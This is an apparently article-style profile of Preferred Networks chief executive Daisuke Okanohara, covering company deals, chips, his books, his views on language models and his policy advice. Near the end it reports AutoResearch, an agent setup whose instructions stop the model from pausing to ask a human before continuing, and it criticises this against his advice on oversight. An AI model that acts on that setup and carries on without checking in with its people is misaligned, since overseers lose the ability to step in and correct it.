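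In *PFN to Absorb and Merge with Subsidiary PFE to Bolster Development* (2025), Preferred Networks announced that it would absorb its subsidiary Preferred Elements on 1 July 2025, taking over its business and intellectual property. It expected to use its resources more efficiently and to adapt PLaMo to particular industries and companies. Of the company's two sets of biographies from that month, the English one, *Biographies*, still calls Okanohara chief executive of Preferred Elements, while the Japanese one leaves the post out. The English text was probably out of date, because the post ended with the merger.

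PLaMo continued under PFN and gained Japan's Digital Agency, which leads the government's digital policy, as a customer. According to the agency's *Launch of PLaMo Translate for Use in the Government AI Project "Gennai"*, it planned to offer PLaMo's translation service to its own staff from December 2025 and to other ministries from 2026.

PFN is now on the third generation of PLaMo. Preferred Networks' *plamo-3-translate* describes the new translation model that the company put into the service on 7 October 2026. The previous version wrote fluent Japanese but often translated too freely, sometimes added or dropped information, and was less capable in languages other than Japanese and English. For the new one, PFN used several hundred times as much training text and computation for generating data. The company rates its quality among the best in the world, at a few percent of the price of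 existing translation and language-model services. The announcement does not mention Okanohara, who is now chief executive.

### Running the whole company

Okanohara told Gakusei Shinbun that PFN has four businesses: AI products for industry, AI chips, computing power, and large language models. His two largest announcements since the summer of 2026 concern the first two.

On 31 August 2026 PFN signed a capital and business alliance with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which makes power plants, aircraft and defence equipment. The companies had agreed in June to develop AI together for machines in infrastructure and national security. Mitsubishi Heavy is to buy 10 billion yen of new PFN shares under the new agreement, according to Preferred Networks' *三菱重工とPFN、資本業務提携契約を締結* (2026) ("Mitsubishi Heavy and PFN sign capital and business alliance"). When PFN published the terms on 16 September, the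 purchase still depended on its shareholders' approval and other procedures.

Okanohara said that besides improving the model, developers of AI for such critical systems have to understand the constraints of each site, make the system reliable and quick enough to run continuously, and design hardware and software together. He expects Mitsubishi Heavy to contribute its experience with equipment, control and safe operation.

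The money would be significant for PFN. Toyota, one of its best-known investors, put in 10.5 billion yen in 2017, and in December 2024 PFN raised 19 billion yen from investors and lenders led by the financial company SBI.

PFN also needs money for chips. Okanohara's slides for a finance ministry institute, *生成AIの進化と未来* ("The evolution and future of generative AI", 2026), give 2027 as the date for PFN's next processor, the MN-Core L1000. In October 2026 NEDO selected PFN and the American chip company Tenstorrent for a five-year project on later processors. PFN will develop AI chiplets, small chips that combine into a larger processor, with memory stacked in layers for faster access to data. Tenstorrent will develop chiplets for general computing that can protect data during processing. The two companies will work together on combining the parts, using light as well as electricity to carry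 data. Five Japanese universities and research institutes will develop scientific and physical applications, according to ACN Newswire's *PFN and Tenstorrent Selected for NEDO Project* (2026).

The cost of chips is also the main reason for PFN's plan to list its shares. In early 2025, Okanohara told CNBC in an interview carried by NBC San Diego that he expected PFN to need "huge funds" when it brought semiconductors and other hardware to the world market. He thought it would aim to go public then, in about three to five years. In a September 2026 article for the technology news site DIGITIMES, *Preferred Networks eyes an IPO as Japan's AI chip ambitions outgrow private funding*, Hsiao (2026) reported that PFN was preparing to give up its independence because making AI chips in volume now costs more than designing them.

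The two accounts agree on the intention to list and the reason for it, but the date is less certain. Okanohara's estimate suggests 2028 to 2030, but PFN plans to release the L1000 in 2027 and could need the money sooner. PFN's announcement of the Mitsubishi Heavy deal, a week after Hsiao's report, doesn't mention a listing.

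## Books and public statements on AI

Okanohara has written a monthly column, AI最前線 ("AI front line"), for the trade magazine Nikkei Robotics since 2015, ten years before he became PFN's chief executive. His books on AI range from works for specialists to a short paperback without equations.

| Year | Title | Publisher | Reader or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 高速文字列解析の世界 ("The world of high-speed string analysis") | Iwanami Shoten | Compression, full-text search and text mining |
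| 2021–22 | ディープラーニングを支える技術 ("The technology behind deep learning"), two volumes | Gijutsu-Hyoron | The basics of deep learning |
| 2022 | AI技術の最前線 ("The front line of AI technology") | Nikkei BP | Individual topics in depth |
| 2023 | 拡散モデル ("Diffusion models") | Iwanami Shoten | Specialists |
| 2023 | 大規模言語モデルは新たな知能か ("Are large language models a new intelligence?") | Iwanami Shoten | General readers |
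| 2024 | 生成AIのしくみ ("How generative AI works") | Iwanami Shoten | General readers |

The descriptions of the 2021 to 2023 books in the table's last column are Okanohara's own, from *AIはゲームをどのように変えるのか* ("How will AI change games?"), a talk he gave to game developers in August 2023. The Nikkei BP book collects 73 pieces from his column, which was still running when Preferred Networks published his biography in July 2025.

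Okanohara's book on diffusion models won the Okawa Publications Prize. Developers train these models by adding random noise to images or other data and teaching a neural network to reverse the process, as Higham, Higham and Grindrod (2025) explain in *Diffusion Models for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The network can then start from pure noise and remove it a little at a time to produce a new image.

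### A new kind of intelligence?

Okanohara's book on large language models came out in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT. It has 132 pages and is part of Iwanami's popular science series. According to the summary in the National Diet Library's catalogue, it covers how the models work, what they will make possible, whether they will explain how people acquire language, and the good and bad sides of "the new intelligence". That phrase implies that the models are a new intelligence, which the book's title poses as a question. But Okanohara may not have written the summary, which came from a library service.

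Yokota (2023), a former editor-in-chief of the magazine Nikkei Computer, reviewed the book for an association of embedded-systems companies. Most books on ChatGPT at the time dealt with business, tips for users or the law, so he valued one that explained the technology. He was particularly interested in its discussion of why language had been so hard for computers to process, and credited the discussion's depth to Okanohara's student research.

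Yokota also quotes the book's warning that even experts do not properly understand the uses, limits and dangers of these systems, which can acquire abilities their designers never planned. According to another passage Yokota quotes, few kinds of research carry so little risk, because developers can predict the return on their investment.

These sound contradictory, but they concern different things. In his talks, Okanohara cites a 2020 finding by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that a language model's prediction error L falls as a power of the computation C spent on training:

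L ∝ C^(−α).

Kaplan's team measured α at about 0.05, so ten times the computation reduces the error in predicting text by about 11%. A company can estimate this reduction from small models before paying for a large one. But it can't use the formula to predict which abilities will come with the lower error. Okanohara told the game developers that some abilities, such as logical reasoning and tool use, improve suddenly as models grow.

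The same talk sets out why he thinks the models understand language. A language model gives a text of n words the probability

p(w₁ … wₙ) = ∏ p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁),

which means that it predicts each word from all the words before it. Nobody has to label the training data, because the text itself supplies the right answers. Okanohara's example is a sentence in which the narrator, "for these reasons", goes somewhere with his father to ask for advice. To predict the missing place, a model has to work out who the two people are, what the reasons were and where people go for that sort of advice. The prediction is only an exercise, and the understanding is a side effect.

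In his April 2026 talk at the finance ministry's institute, Okanohara put this more strongly. He asked whether language models merely parrot what they have read and answered "No!" He said that if a model has read a whole detective novel and can predict the name after "I've got it! The culprit is …", it has understood the novel and made the inference.

That is a good argument about a model that predicts well for the right reasons. But models predict with varying accuracy, and the trigram model in his 2007 paper predicted words well enough to produce nonsense that sounded plausible. A model could also name the culprit because its training data included a review that gave away the ending. In his 2023 slides, Okanohara claims only that predicting well and understanding mostly coincide, which allows for these cases better than his later slides do.

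### How the models differ from people

In a May 2024 trade-show talk, *生成AIの進化と今後の展望* ("The evolution and future prospects of generative AI"), Okanohara said that large language models, like people, learn both by inferring general rules from individual cases and by reading the rules in text such as a textbook. Earlier machine-learning programs had to infer the rules from cases.

Language models and people memorize facts very differently. Okanohara cited research by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, which found that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, but only after it has been trained on each fact at least 100 times, and ideally 1,000, in different words. If the wording never changes, the model memorizes the sentence without learning the fact. To teach a model that PFN's headquarters are in Otemachi, a district of Tokyo, developers would have to write that fact in 100 ways, while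 a person needs to hear it only once or twice. This repetition is needed only in training, since a model can use a fact in the user's prompt immediately.

In *大規模言語モデル開発の展望と今後の課題* ("Prospects and challenges in developing large language models"), Okanohara told language researchers in March 2024 that language models were far behind people in what he called psychological models, presumably the ability to work out what someone else thinks or wants. He said this seriously hampered their use of language, and he doubted that more of the same training would close the gap.

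He also expected models to stop growing at around one or two trillion parameters for the time being, and better training data to make up much of the difference. By April 2026 he was saying that gains from training on more text had levelled off. He said progress now came from data that AI had improved or generated, and from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. He expected the computation used for this to overtake that used for the original training.

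### Can a language model explain human language?

Okanohara believes that computers will eventually reproduce human language processing, and that researchers will learn exactly which algorithms people use. Takigawa and Orita (2024) quote and dispute this view in *大規模言語モデルは人間の言語能力の解明に役立つのか？* ("Can large language models help explain human language ability?"), a discussion in the science magazine Kagaku. Okanohara had debated the subject with them in an earlier instalment and by e-mail.

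Ichigaku Takigawa, who works on machine learning at Kyoto University, objects that prediction is not explanation. Scientists test a hypothesis against observations, but developers build a machine-learning model to fit the observations, so the fit proves little. Many models can fit the same limited data equally well. He says that treating a language model as a theory of human language is like treating an aeroplane as an explanation of how birds fly.

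Naho Orita of Waseda University, who studies how children learn their first language, adds that the models don't learn as children do. The models receive a different amount and kind of language, and they learn things in a different order.

Takigawa unintentionally supplies part of a reply when he points out that a proper experiment on language acquisition would require some children to fail to learn a language, which no ethics committee could allow. Researchers can do this to a model by removing a grammatical construction from its training text and seeing whether it learns the construction anyway. That would help to show how much grammar a learner can get from examples alone. Linguists have long disputed this, and some think people are born with much of their grammar. The experiment wouldn't show that children learn the same way. So the models may well help to explain human language, but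 Okanohara's expectation that everything will become clear goes much further.

Orita describes Okanohara as a former student of Tsujii's. Tsujii's own view was less one-sided. Takigawa remembers him saying in 2014 that Noam Chomsky, the best-known defender of the idea that grammar is inborn, had the wrong methods but the right research programme.

### AI as infrastructure

Okanohara compares the infrastructure he expects AI to become with electricity and water. If computing power keeps growing exponentially, uses that look absurdly expensive become ordinary within a decade or two. The hundreds-of-millions-fold gain he gave Gakusei Shinbun was far too large for growth of 1.5 times a year, but it fits the rate in his April 2026 slides, where he put growth in the computing power used to build AI at 4.6 times a year. At that rate, a hundred-million-fold gain takes just over twelve years. He may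 have conflated the two rates in the interview.

A rate of 1.5 describes computers getting faster, while a rate of 4.6 also reflects companies buying far more of them, which takes money and electricity. According to the same slides, American spending on AI data centres has passed 1% of the country's economic output, and one forecast has it reaching 6%, a share he compares with railway building in the 1880s. He expects shortages of computing power and electricity, rather than a lack of demand, to hold AI back. AI is becoming infrastructure in a more literal sense than his original argument required, because the data centres it runs on have to be built.

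Okanohara says that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls each year to between a hundredth and a thousandth of what it was, so something that costs 10,000 yen now might cost 10 yen next year. That would make many currently impractical uses ordinary without any new data centres.

His claim about falling prices also undermines one of his market estimates. He values AI help with programming at $8 an hour, or 2.88 million yen a year for full-time use. For 26 million programmers, that makes a market of 75 trillion yen. At the rate he gives, the same help would cost eight cents an hour or less a year later. The market could keep its value only if programmers used at least 100 times as much help or paid for better models. Customers have been spending more so far. He cites annualized revenue in February 2026 of $24 billion for OpenAI and $14 billion for Anthropic.

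He now describes a data centre as a factory that turns electricity into tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Using figures from a talk at Nvidia's 2026 conference, he estimates that one gigawatt could produce 23 trillion tokens a day. At $6 per million tokens, this would bring in about $50 billion a year. He suggests that data centres could do materials research when demand is low.

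Okanohara points out a limit to the comparison with electricity. Units of electricity are interchangeable, but he expects customers to pay extra for what he calls "coloured" tokens, which are worth more because of the country or company that produces them. PFN hopes to sell Japanese ones.

### Advice to the government

Okanohara belongs to the panel on Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, the government's voluntary guidance for companies that develop, provide or use AI. He has also taken part in a government round table on AI with "next-generation leaders".

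In February 2024 he spoke to an education ministry panel on university research into semiconductors. In *未来社会での先端半導体の活用領域* ("Where future society will use advanced semiconductors"), he predicted that widespread use of AI would add more than 2,000 terawatt-hours a year to the world's electricity consumption, about twice what Japan uses. Since he expected power generation to stay roughly the same, he wanted research into chips that do much more computing and move much more data for each unit of power. He asked the ministry to:

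- show researchers why semiconductors are an attractive field;
- give researchers access to the latest computers and AI models, with specialists to help them;
- promote the use of AI in scientific research;
- get more people moving back and forth between companies and universities.

He repeated the requests to another of the ministry's panels on 14 May. Both times he mentioned that PFN, his own company, could help build and maintain the models.

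At the May meeting, Okanohara also proposed that Japan aim to develop AI within three years that could pass the qualifying exams for nine professions, including doctors, lawyers, patent attorneys, accountants and pharmacists. He warned that passing an exam was a long way from doing the job, and thought AI would take up to ten years to be able to support half of these professionals' work. By April 2026 he could report that AI had reached the pass mark in the medical and accountancy exams.

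Okanohara told the panel that AI should support particular tasks instead of replacing jobs. Ten days later, at the trade show, he gave business visitors forecasts that AI would automate 50% of current 仕事 ("jobs" or "work") and that hundreds of millions of people would change jobs. The 50% figure came from a careers website. Because 仕事 is ambiguous, his statements don't strictly conflict, but the trade show audience heard a much more disruptive prediction.

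In fiscal 2022, Okanohara received the Contemporary Master Craftsman award (現代の名工), which Japan's labour ministry gives to outstanding skilled workers, for his work as a data scientist. He won the main KDDI Foundation Award the same year.

### The case for Japanese AI

In his finance ministry talk, Okanohara asked whether Japan needed its own generative AI, and began with the arguments against it. Anyone can use the leading American models at a reasonable price. Good open models are available, many of them Chinese. Building a leading model costs tens or hundreds of billions of yen, and the result may be worse than a free one. He said Japan was in a group of countries about a year behind the United States, while China was only a few months behind.

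He still concluded that Japan must continue building its own models. Foreign suppliers could change their terms or withhold their best models, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos from the public because the model was good at cyberattacks. Some customers refuse to send confidential data abroad. If Japan stopped building models, it would lose the know-how and go on paying foreign companies for them. He also wanted models that were free of other countries' biases and would protect Japanese culture and social norms.

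Not all of these reasons require a Japanese model. A company can run a Chinese open model on its own computers without sending any data abroad, and can keep using it if the developer stops releasing new ones. The point about know-how is stronger, because downloading a model doesn't give anyone the experience of building one. A model trained to protect Japanese norms is not neutral either, since most of a language model's bias comes from the data that people choose for it, as Takigawa notes in Kagaku.

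Okanohara estimates that only 20% to 30% of what Japan spends on AI services stays in the country, though he says the figure could be well off. The largest share of the spending, 28%, pays for AI chips, and much of the money would still go abroad if the data centres were in Japan. A Japanese model running on American chips would therefore do little to keep the money in the country. PFN sells both a Japanese model, PLaMo, and Japanese-designed chips, so it stands to gain whether the government accepts the case for Japanese models or the case for Japanese chips.

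### Risk and safety

In an April 2026 talk, Okanohara said that AI's risks had become real over the previous year. His examples were complaints about the data companies use for training, AI vendors reading users' conversations, military use of generative AI, decisions by AI agents in the Iran war, and bias in models from any country, "not only China".

Okanohara advises people to decide what an AI agent may see and do, because it treats confidential and public information alike if it can reach both. He also recommends breaking large jobs into suitable tasks, checking the agent's work as it goes along and being able to step in. He called OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, convenient but very dangerous.

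This is hard to reconcile with another example in the same talk. Okanohara used AutoResearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, to show that AI can now optimize anything people can measure. AutoResearch lets a language model run experiments to improve the training of another one. Its instructions forbid the model to stop and ask whether it should continue, because the human may be asleep, and a sleeping person cannot step in.

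In 2024 he promised that PFN would check the safety of its 100-billion-parameter model, with help from academics, before releasing it. He also included theoretical guarantees of safety in a list of open research problems he gave the education ministry. By July 2025 PFN had a manager in charge of promoting AI governance, Kenta Oono. *Preferred NetworksのAIガバナンスへの取り組み* (大野, 2025) ("Preferred Networks' approach to AI governance"), which he presented at a safety symposium, describes the company's work. In his own talks, Okanohara neither calls for nor opposes binding regulation.
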